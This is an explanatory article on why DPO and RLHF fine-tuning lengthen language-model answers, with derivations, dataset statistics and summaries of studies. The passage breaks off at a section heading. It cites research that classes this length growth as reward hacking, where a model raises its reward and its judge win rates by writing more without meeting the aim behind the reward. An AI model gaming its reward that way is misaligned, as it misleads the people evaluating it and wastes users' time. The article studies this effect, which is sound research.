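# Response length in preference fine-tuning of language models, and how it depends on dataset size

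## What preference fine-tuning is and what length growth means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller set of examples chosen to make it a useful assistant. Preference fine-tuning is the part of fine-tuning that uses comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person or another model judged better. Models often write longer answers after preference fine-tuning, even when the better responses in the training data are only slightly longer than the worse ones. It is harder to tell whether this effect depends on the number of comparisons, partly because adding comparisons usually also changes several other things.

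### Tokens and the end of a response

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds that pair as a new unit, and repeats. The final vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words are one token each. Several paragraphs of English come to some hundreds of tokens. All lengths below are in tokens.

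Given a prompt and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. One entry in the vocabulary is an end token, which has no text of its own. In the definition that *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) gives, every finished sequence closes with this token, the length of a response is the number of tokens up to and including it, and a sequence in which it never appears has infinite length. (In practice the software also imposes a cap.)

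Language models have no separate setting for length. A response continues until the model produces the end token, so its length depends on how likely that token is at each position. If the probability were the same at every position, the average response would be 100 tokens long at 1% and 200 at 0.5%. In real models the end token is very unlikely in mid-sentence and much more likely once the question has been answered, but the arithmetic shows roughly how small a shift can double the length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that networks trained to predict an end token track in their internal states how far the sequence has run, so they do not treat each position independently. Training can also make the end token less likely. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) discusses image-captioning models that, after fine-tuning on long captions, continue after they have covered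 everything in the picture, partly for this reason.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

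Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example response, $|y|$ is its length, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before that position. The model's adjustable weights are $\theta$, the probabilities it assigns with those weights are $\pi_\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to a token in the example. The last term in the sum is for the end token, so SFT also trains the model to stop where the examples stop.

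### Rewards from comparisons

SFT needs people to write good answers, but it is often easier to get them to choose between two answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the older method of using these choices, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), before proposing their own.

Both methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

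$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$. The chance that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$ is 50% if their rewards are equal, 73% if the reward of $y_w$ is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, so that the scores make the observed choices as probable as possible. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to maximise

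$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. For each response the trained model writes, we compute the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and the KL divergence is the average of these values. It is zero when the two models are identical. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift to odd outputs on which the reward model's scores mean little.

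### Direct Preference Optimisation

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For any reward function, the model that maximises the objective above has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

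$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the result is a loss on the language model itself. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is then

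$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose some steps later, with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has become 7.4 times as likely as it was and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are then about +0.2 and −0.3, the difference is 0.5, and the loss has dropped to 0.47. A pair affects the model's updates most when the model still ranks it wrongly, and less as the difference grows.

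The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. A long response can therefore build up a larger total than a short one. *Limite 1B*, a 2026 technical report, averages the log-ratio per token for this reason.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, because the same difference in implicit reward then requires a larger change in the probabilities. But Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the KL constraint in DPO holds only at the optimum of the loss, not during the training steps before it. Two runs with the same $\beta$ can therefore end at quite different distances from the reference model.

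### Length growth and length gap

Length growth is the increase in mean response length after fine-tuning, measured on the same prompts with the same decoding settings (the rules for picking tokens, including any cap on their number). It is easily confused with the length gap in the training data, which is the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

In an invented example, a preference dataset has three pairs. The chosen and rejected responses have 90 and 70 tokens in the first pair, 60 and 70 in the second, and 110 and 105 in the third. The gaps are +20, −10 and +5, which average to +5. Before training, the model's answers to three test prompts have 80, 100 and 120 tokens, a mean of 100. After training, its answers to the same prompts have 110, 150 and 160 tokens, a mean of 140. Length growth is 40 tokens, or 40%, from data with a mean gap of 5 tokens. Real datasets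 also often have small gaps, and the growth can be many times larger than the gap.

A longer answer takes longer to read and costs more to generate, because the model runs once for each token. The extra length is worthwhile when it carries information the reader wanted.

A less obvious problem with length growth is that it distorts evaluation. Developers commonly rate a model by having a stronger model compare its answers with another model's, and these judges tend to rate longer answers higher. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that a model can raise its win rate on AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this type, simply by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) introduced a correction. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then uses the regression to calculate the win rate with the effect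 of length removed. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

### How the effect came to light

Researchers had noticed longer outputs after RLHF since at least 2020 and had mostly attributed them to a quirk of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the increase more closely by running PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model in three settings. Mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (general questions with human labels), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions with upvotes as labels) and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (dialogue with machine-made pairs).

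They then sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If PPO had made answers better at a given length, the gain would have turned up there. On WebGPT the gain within bins was 2% of the total, on RLCD 27% and on Stack 53%; the rest came from a shift into longer bins. (The Stack answers had started close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow.)

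In a further experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred this model's answers to the SFT model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. But the annotators may not have been judging by length alone. When the researchers took the longest of eight SFT samples for each WebGPT prompt, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty prevented mere padding, which left more descriptive answers as the easiest way to add length. PPO also did not increase length when it used a reward model for harmlessness, under which a short refusal often scores well.

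Length also grows under DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. An appendix to the same paper reports this growth in all three settings, though it is smaller than under PPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) was the first dedicated study of the problem, and used a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset. The DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as the responses in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes length growth as a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without meeting the aim behind it.

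The effect has persisted in newer models. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained two models on 10,461 comparisons labelled by human annotators, using three random seeds for each model. Both models' responses grew longer by far more than the variation between seeds. However, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that answers on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, became shorter after DPO while their win rate rose.

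| Source | Setting | Mean tokens before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | RLCD | 59 | 68 | +15% |
| Singhal and colleagues | Stack | 203 | 248 | +22% |
| Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | 100 | 164 | +64% |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 289 | 385 | +33% |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter model | 310 | 378 | +22% |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | ArenaHard, from an SFT model | 1,254 | 921 | −27% |
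| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | ArenaHard, from an instruction-tuned model | 580 | 533 | −8% |

The rows differ in model, data, prompts and decoding, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The SFT model whose answers shortened most had been writing very long ones, which may partly explain the drop.

### Pairs, steps, epochs and distance

None of these comparisons varies the amount of data. To ask what more data does, one has to keep four quantities apart.

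Dataset size, $N$, is the number of distinct preference pairs. A training step is one update of the weights, computed from a batch of pairs, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The number of steps is $N$ times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. With a batch size of 100, one epoch on 10,000 pairs takes 100 steps, and so do ten epochs on 1,000 pairs. Both runs update the weights equally often, but the second uses a tenth as many distinct pairs and repeats them over ten epochs. If the second run stopped after one epoch, it would have only 10 steps, and any difference in response length between the two runs could be due to less data or to less training.

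In RLHF the number of pairs and the number of training steps are even less closely linked, because the pairs train the reward model and the language model's step count is set separately. Singhal and colleagues had 100,000 pairs for Stack and 19,600 for WebGPT, yet usually ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps. In DPO the pairs train the language model directly, and during the first epoch every additional step also adds new pairs. Park and colleagues saw answers reach almost twice the SFT model's length within the first tenth of an epoch. Because they observed this early in training on a large dataset, we can't infer from it how long a model's answers would end up if it had only that tenth of the pairs and trained on them to the end.

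The fourth quantity, distance from the reference model, is an outcome of training and is measured by KL divergence. More steps usually increase it, but it is not a reliable indicator of length. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two. When they added a penalty on length, runs with a small $\beta$ matched the length of ordinary runs at $\beta = 0.5$ but were further from the reference model. Ferrara and colleagues report a clearer case, in which DPO and a variant that corrects for annotators' preference for length both ended at a KL divergence of 0.033 per token on their smaller model, with mean lengths of 385 and 341 tokens. The divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so at this rate the longer answers total about 13 and the shorter about 11. A study that reports only the total can therefore make a model look further from its reference merely because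 it writes more.

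## Why preferred responses tend to be longer

In many preference datasets, the chosen response is longer on average than the rejected one. Part of this gap arises because the people or language models choosing between responses tend to favor longer ones. Another part arises because developers often get the better response from a larger model, which also writes more.

### Human raters and language-model judges

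When people compare two answers, they slightly favor the longer one. In the human preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The difference in length was close to zero in most pairs, and a response's chance of being chosen rose only weakly with its length.

One likely reason is that prompts seldom specify a length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could be answered in a few sentences or several pages. A rater who doesn't know which the user wanted has little reason to mark down the fuller answer. Longer answers are also more likely to contain mistakes, but the same paper notes that raters may miss them when the task is hard.

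Language models used as judges also tend to prefer longer responses, and this preference can carry over to models trained on their labels. The most direct evidence comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). They paired responses from two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They then relabeled the same pairs with GPT-4o. Its labels matched the originals on 80.5% of pairs, so the two datasets differed only in which response was marked as chosen in about one pair in five. After DPO, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels gave answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts that were about 200 characters, or roughly 50 tokens, longer than those of the model trained on the original labels. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o's preference for long responses is the likely cause.

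Reversing a fifth of the preference labels can substantially change the mean length gap (chosen minus rejected), because each reversed pair's gap changes sign. If a judge reverses a fraction $f$ of the pairs, and the originally chosen responses in those pairs were shorter by $d$ tokens on average, the mean gap rises by $2fd$ tokens. With $f = 0.2$ and $d = 100$, it rises by 40 tokens.

Judges often choose an answer other than the longest. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest candidate won for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length had no influence. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31, so a straight-line fit on length would account for about a tenth of the variation in reward. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems right. But even a weak correlation is enough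 to make preferred responses longer on average than rejected ones, and the gap grows when developers pair the best candidate with the worst.

The length gap between preferred and rejected responses depends on how developers choose the pairs. Suppose that length and reward are jointly normal among the candidates for a prompt, with correlation $\rho$, and that the lengths have standard deviation $s$. If the judge ranks two candidates picked at random, the expected gap is about $1.13\rho s$. If developers pair the best and worst of five candidates, it is about $2.33\rho s$. With $\rho = 0.3$ and $s = 100$ tokens, the gap roughly doubles from 34 tokens to 70, even though the judge is the same.

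Whether longer responses are preferred also depends on the prompts and the intended reader. *ProDS* (2025) found that on the test set of WizardLM, a collection of instructions, the responses GPT-4 preferred were 7% shorter than the ones it rejected. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes preference pairs made for different types of reader. Chosen and rejected responses were nearly equal in length overall, but for AI professors the chosen responses were clearly longer, perhaps because GPT-4 associated experts with a desire for every detail.

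### Pairs from a large and a small model

Some developers choose the preferred response by the size of the model that wrote it, without using a judge. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Part of the preference data for the Instruct models, which answer without a long reasoning trace, pairs a chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model with a rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For another part, GPT-4.1 scored responses from a pool of models. The researchers made sure the pool included weak models, and they used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

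Both parts had a large length gap. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, which is several paragraphs of text. For the pairs built from a large and a small model, the corresponding figure was 564 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the gap in these pairs to larger models writing longer responses. In the judged pairs, GPT-4.1's preference for longer responses contributed, and using the worst response as the rejected one probably widened the gap further, for the reason given above.

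*Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, shows a similar pattern. Many of its chosen responses come from proprietary models, while most of its rejected ones come from smaller models. Most responses of both kinds are between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long, but short responses are notably more common among the rejected ones.

However, a larger model doesn't always write more. In the data that Geng and colleagues built by the size rule, the chosen responses were shorter on average, by 67 tokens when the two Qwen models had 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and by 541 tokens when they had 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion. They suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Olmo 3's small model was about the same size as the smallest of these, but its responses were usually shorter than the larger model's, so size alone doesn't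 predict the difference in length.

The effect of model size disappears when both responses come from the model that is about to be trained. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the median length gap, chosen minus rejected, for such pairs generated with a Llama model. The gap was −30 for prompts from HelpSteer2 and −16 for prompts from UltraFeedback, two public preference datasets, so more than half of the chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones.

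### Length with and without content

Geng and colleagues read through their pairs and found that the larger model gave more detail on some knowledge questions. On some questions with brief answers, it wrote out its reasoning while the smaller model gave only the result. A model that learns to do the same may write responses that are both longer and better, so a length gap is not necessarily a fault in the data.

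Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to distinguish useful length from padding. They had GPT-4 write answers under various instructions and then judge them against its ordinary answers. An ordinary answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons, and answers padded with broad, unrelated details did much worse than the ordinary ones. But answers written under an instruction to be comprehensive beat the ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise answers.

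Hu and colleagues explain the results by dividing quality into two components. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in a response, which they measure by conditional entropy. In their data, it rises with the number of words. On this account, a judge favours long answers mainly because they usually contain more information.

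The pasted answers are good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't just reward word count. The result for detailed answers is harder to interpret, because conditional entropy measures how unpredictable a text is given the prompt, not whether a reader wanted the extra material. In one of the paper's own examples, a model asked whether a tweet was offensive wrote well over 500 words. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a reference answer of about 200 words, but human raters preferred the reference answer.

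A preference label records which response was preferred, but not which of these reasons decided the comparison. The label is the same whether the longer answer was preferred because it included a proof step that the shorter one lacked or because it merely looked thorough.

### The mean gap and the share of longer responses

Studies describe the length gap with different statistics, and these can disagree about the same data. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* uses 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people wrote and ranked the responses. The chosen response was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and in the remaining 223 the two were within 10 words of each other. The chosen response was therefore clearly longer in 59% of pairs and clearly shorter in 34%. (The paper then adds word limits to the prompts, which should turn every longer chosen response into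 a rejected one. It gives the number of reversals as 1,083 and not 1,894, so one of the figures may be a slip.)

The mean gap depends on the size of the differences as well as on these counts. If the differences averaged 50 words in both directions, and we count the 223 close pairs as zero, chosen responses would be about 13 words longer on average. If the longer chosen responses were longer by only 20 words and the shorter ones still shorter by 50, chosen responses would be about 5 words shorter on average, although most would still be longer than the rejected response. A few responses that run to the length limit can have the same effect on the mean.

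The means in public data vary widely:

| Source | How the chosen response was picked | Mean length, chosen | Mean length, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference learning in shades of gray* | Human preference | 956 characters | 940 characters | +2% |
| *PIKA* | Reward model | 5,343 characters | 4,969 characters | +8% |
| Geng and colleagues, on the Tülu 3 data | GPT-4o scores | 444 tokens | 441 tokens | +1% |
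| Geng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 709 tokens | 777 tokens | −9% |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 779 tokens | 1,041 tokens | −25% |
| Geng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 777 tokens | 1,318 tokens | −41% |

The mean length gap between preferred and rejected responses is positive but small when a person, a reward model or a judge chose between them. The same is true in the dialogue and summarisation data that Park and colleagues used. Even when the mean is small, individual pairs can have large gaps in either direction. Olmo 3's 80th percentiles can't be compared with the means in the table because they describe the long end of the distribution.

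### Olmo 3's length filter

Ettinger and colleagues noticed that models trained on their unfiltered pairs wrote much longer answers. They therefore filtered the chat and multi-turn conversations so that the chosen and rejected responses differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. They left the other data unfiltered because longer responses had helped with reasoning tasks. They chose the final model by trying several cutoffs, comparing scores with response lengths, and reading the answers.

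With the filter, answers after DPO became substantially shorter. Scores fell on benchmarks where long answers help, particularly the competition mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH. But when team members compared answers informally, they almost always preferred the model that wrote shorter answers, and they accepted the lower scores.

The order reversed after the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model that started from the filtered data ended up better than one that had started with higher scores and longer answers. Runs from the unfiltered model also showed signs of instability earlier. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the cap on response length caused the reversal. Reinforcement learning allowed 8,000 tokens per response, and a model that uses fewer tokens for each step can fit more reasoning under that limit. A filter on length also changes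 which prompts and pairs remain, so the smaller gap may not explain the whole effect.

### What happens to the gap in a subset

To study the effect of dataset size, researchers usually train on subsets of a larger dataset. If they draw the pairs at random, the expected mean gap is the same at every size, and only the sampling error changes. For a dataset whose gaps have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the mean gap in a random subset of $N$ pairs is about

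$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

as long as the subset is a small part of the whole. (It shrinks faster as $N$ approaches the size of the full dataset.) Reducing the error by half takes four times as many pairs.

Suppose chosen responses in the full dataset are on average 20 tokens longer than rejected ones, and the difference has a standard deviation of 300 tokens across pairs. In a random subset of 10,000 pairs, the mean difference has a standard error of 3 tokens, so it will be close to 20. The standard error is 9.5 tokens with 1,000 pairs and 30 with 100. In about one in four subsets of 100 pairs, the chosen responses would be shorter on average than the rejected ones. A difference in response length between one small run and one large run could therefore be due to which pairs were sampled. Repeating the small run with several random subsets would show how much of the difference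 is due to sampling.

Filtering a dataset can change the expected length gap between preferred and rejected responses, and drawing more pairs with the same filter doesn't correct this. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected 10% of the Skywork-Preference dataset using a score based on the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair. The selected responses were significantly longer than the full dataset's average. This finding is about response length, not the length gap within pairs, but it shows that a filter with no explicit rule about length can still select for it.

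In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) filtered five public DPO datasets using a separate reward model. In four of the five, this model agreed with the dataset's own labels on only 70 to 80% of pairs. The researchers dropped the pairs where it disagreed and selected further by prompt quality and the chosen response's score. The final mixture had 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the largest of the five datasets. If the reward model tends to give longer responses higher scores, as the one in *PIKA* did, this filtering would more often drop pairs whose chosen response is shorter than the rejected one, which would widen the length gap between chosen and rejected responses. The selection also changed the mix of tasks, which could widen or narrow the gap because the usual length of an answer depends on the task. In an early version, the share of information-seeking prompts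 fell by 20 percentage points.

Training on the best-scoring 10% of a dataset instead of all of it reduces the number of pairs and may also change the length gap between preferred and rejected responses. If the model trained on the smaller set writes longer answers, we can't tell which change was responsible.

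## How the DPO loss rewards length

In many preference datasets, the chosen responses are only a few per cent longer than the rejected ones, yet DPO can make a model's answers a third longer. Some of this growth comes from the form of the loss, which sums log-ratios over all the tokens of a response.

### A total over tokens

Let $s_t$ be the log-ratio for the token at position $t$, given the tokens before it. DPO compares the two responses in a pair through the margin

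$$\Delta = \beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} s_{w,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} s_{l,t}\right)$$

and the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$.

Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The total log-probabilities of the two responses have then risen by 3 and 2. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.1, although the language model has learned nothing that distinguishes the two responses. If training had instead lowered every token's log-probability by 0.01, the totals would have changed by −3 and −2, and the margin would be −0.1. Extra tokens enlarge the change in a response's total log-probability, so extra length in the chosen response increases the margin only when that change is upward.

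The reference model in DPO corrects only for the length difference that exists before training, when a 300-token response is far less probable than a 200-token one because more factors are multiplied together. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability makes both responses' totals start at zero, but every later change still adds up token by token. Ordinary DPO is therefore not length-normalised, unlike the variant that divides each total by the response's number of tokens. *Limite 1B* writes its averaged loss with the usual symbol for DPO, so readers have to check the formula to tell the two apart.

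### The gradient on one pair

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write out the gradient of the loss token by token. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right)$$

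The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is the weight of the pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the margin grows.

In a pair with 300 chosen and 200 rejected tokens, a training step raises the log-probabilities of the 300 tokens and lowers those of the 200. Every token except the last in each response continues the text rather than ending it. The step therefore raises the probability of continuing at 299 positions and lowers it at 199, a surplus of 100. It also raises the probability of one end token and lowers that of another, and these two changes roughly cancel. Unless other differences between the two texts absorb the change, the model becomes less likely to stop.

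If the rejected response is the one with 300 tokens, its extra tokens cause the step to make stopping more likely. At the start of training, both pairs have a weight of 0.5, so their effects on length are equal and opposite. The first steps therefore follow the mean length gap in the data, and they push the model toward longer responses even if the chosen responses are only slightly longer on average.

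Lu and colleagues argue that in DPO a long chosen response gets an overestimated reward and contributes more to the update, while a short one gets an underestimated reward and contributes less. The claim about rewards is right whenever the log-ratios are positive on average, but the claim about contributions conflicts with the weight in the formula. A pair with a margin of +0.5 has a weight of 0.38 and a pair with a margin of −0.5 has a weight of 0.62, so pairs with overestimated rewards count for less as training goes on. This slows length growth, though possibly only slightly.

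Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}$$

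A long response has a tiny probability, and the DPO loss is more sensitive to changes in the probability of whichever response in a pair is less likely. This suggests that DPO concentrates on making the chosen response more likely when it is the longer one, and on suppressing the rejected response when that is longer. Suppressing a long rejected response need not make the short chosen response any more likely.

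The formula is correct, but training adjusts the network's weights, not the probabilities directly. A change in the weights alters each probability by an amount proportional to that probability, which cancels the ratio. The gradients of the loss with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities therefore have the same magnitude, $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$, and opposite signs. The ratio is also too large to plausibly determine the updates. If tokens had an average probability of one half, a gap of 100 tokens would give a ratio of about $10^{30}$, and if the ratio did determine the updates, the shorter response would have virtually no effect.

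Liu and colleagues also measured how strongly raw log-probabilities depend on length. In pairs where the chosen response was longer, they counted only as many of its tokens as the rejected response had. This raised its log-probability relative to the rejected response's by about 20 for Llama 2 13B Chat and 18 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. But DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which removes nearly all of this difference at the start of training.

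Their remark about suppression is still plausible on its own. A network can make a long rejected response less likely by changing the words it generates, without becoming more likely to end its output.

### A model with a constant chance of stopping

A deliberately crude model isolates the effect of length. It is an illustration, not a description of a real network. Suppose that a response stops at each token with the same probability $h$, whatever the prompt and the words so far. Its mean length is then $1/h$. A response of length $L$ carries on $L-1$ times and stops once, so its log-probability is $(L-1)\log(1-h) + \log h$. Each response stops exactly once, so the terms in $\log h$ cancel when we subtract, and the margin is

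$$\Delta = \beta\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\,\log\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}$$

where $h_0$ is the stopping probability of the reference model. (SFT has no second response to cancel the end token, which is why it settles at a finite length.)

With $\beta = 0.1$, $h_0 = 1/200$ and the same pair of 300 and 200 tokens, the numbers are:

| Mean length of answers | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin |
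|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 tokens | +0.09 | −0.07 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.41 | −0.81 | 0.040 |
| No limit ($h$ approaches zero) | falls without limit | falls without limit | 0.050 |

Raising the mean response length from 200 tokens to 300, the length of the chosen response, adds about 0.017 to the margin. The loss keeps falling as the mean rises past 300, even though answers longer than that match neither response. At a mean of 1,000 tokens, both responses are less likely than they were at the start, but the rejected one's likelihood has fallen more, and the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

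Even at the limit, the margin of 0.050 reduces the loss for this pair only from 0.693 to 0.668, so a loss curve could look almost flat while answers became several times longer.

Real datasets contain pairs of both kinds. Suppose now that the two responses always differ by 50 tokens and that the longer one is the chosen one in a fraction $p$ of the pairs. Write $m$ for the margin on the pairs whose chosen response is longer; it is $-m$ on the rest. The average loss is

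$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

and it is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$. However, $m$ can't exceed $0.1 \times 50 \times 0.00501 = 0.025$, its value when the model never stops, and $\sigma(0.025)$ is 0.506. Once the longer response is the chosen one in more than about 50.6% of pairs, no finite length minimises the loss.

| Longer response chosen | Mean length gap | Best mean length, $\beta = 0.1$ | Best mean length, $\beta = 0.5$ |
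|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | −0.5 tokens | 111 | 173 |
| 50.0% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 50.2% | +0.2 tokens | 294 | 214 |
| 50.5% | +0.5 tokens | 988 | 238 |
| 51.0% | +1.0 tokens | no limit | 294 |

A gap of one fifth of a token is enough to move the best mean length by almost a hundred tokens because $h$ is so small to begin with. Changing $h$ alters each log-probability only slightly, so the model must change its answers a lot to account for even a slight majority of longer chosen responses. A larger $\beta$ multiplies the effect of each change, so a smaller change is enough, and the threshold rises from 50.6% to 53.1% at $\beta = 0.5$. This agrees with Park and colleagues, who found that smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

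In this model, answers stop getting longer only because training ends or because something other than length separates the responses. If the content of the chosen responses already gives each pair a margin of 3, the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ drops from 0.5 to about 0.05, which makes the push towards longer answers about a tenth as strong. In practice, training also ends long before the model reaches the lengths in the table. When Lu and colleagues trained with DPO for three epochs, answers grew longer with each epoch, as one would expect if the loss itself doesn't stop the growth near those lengths.

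The case where the model never stops also arises in the theory of DPO. In *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, Malladi (2024) points out that a language model can give a tiny probability to each of a great many endless strings, and these can add up to a large share of the total. She also notes that the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO may not exist unless response length is bounded or the reward falls with length.

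### Training only on longer or only on shorter chosen responses

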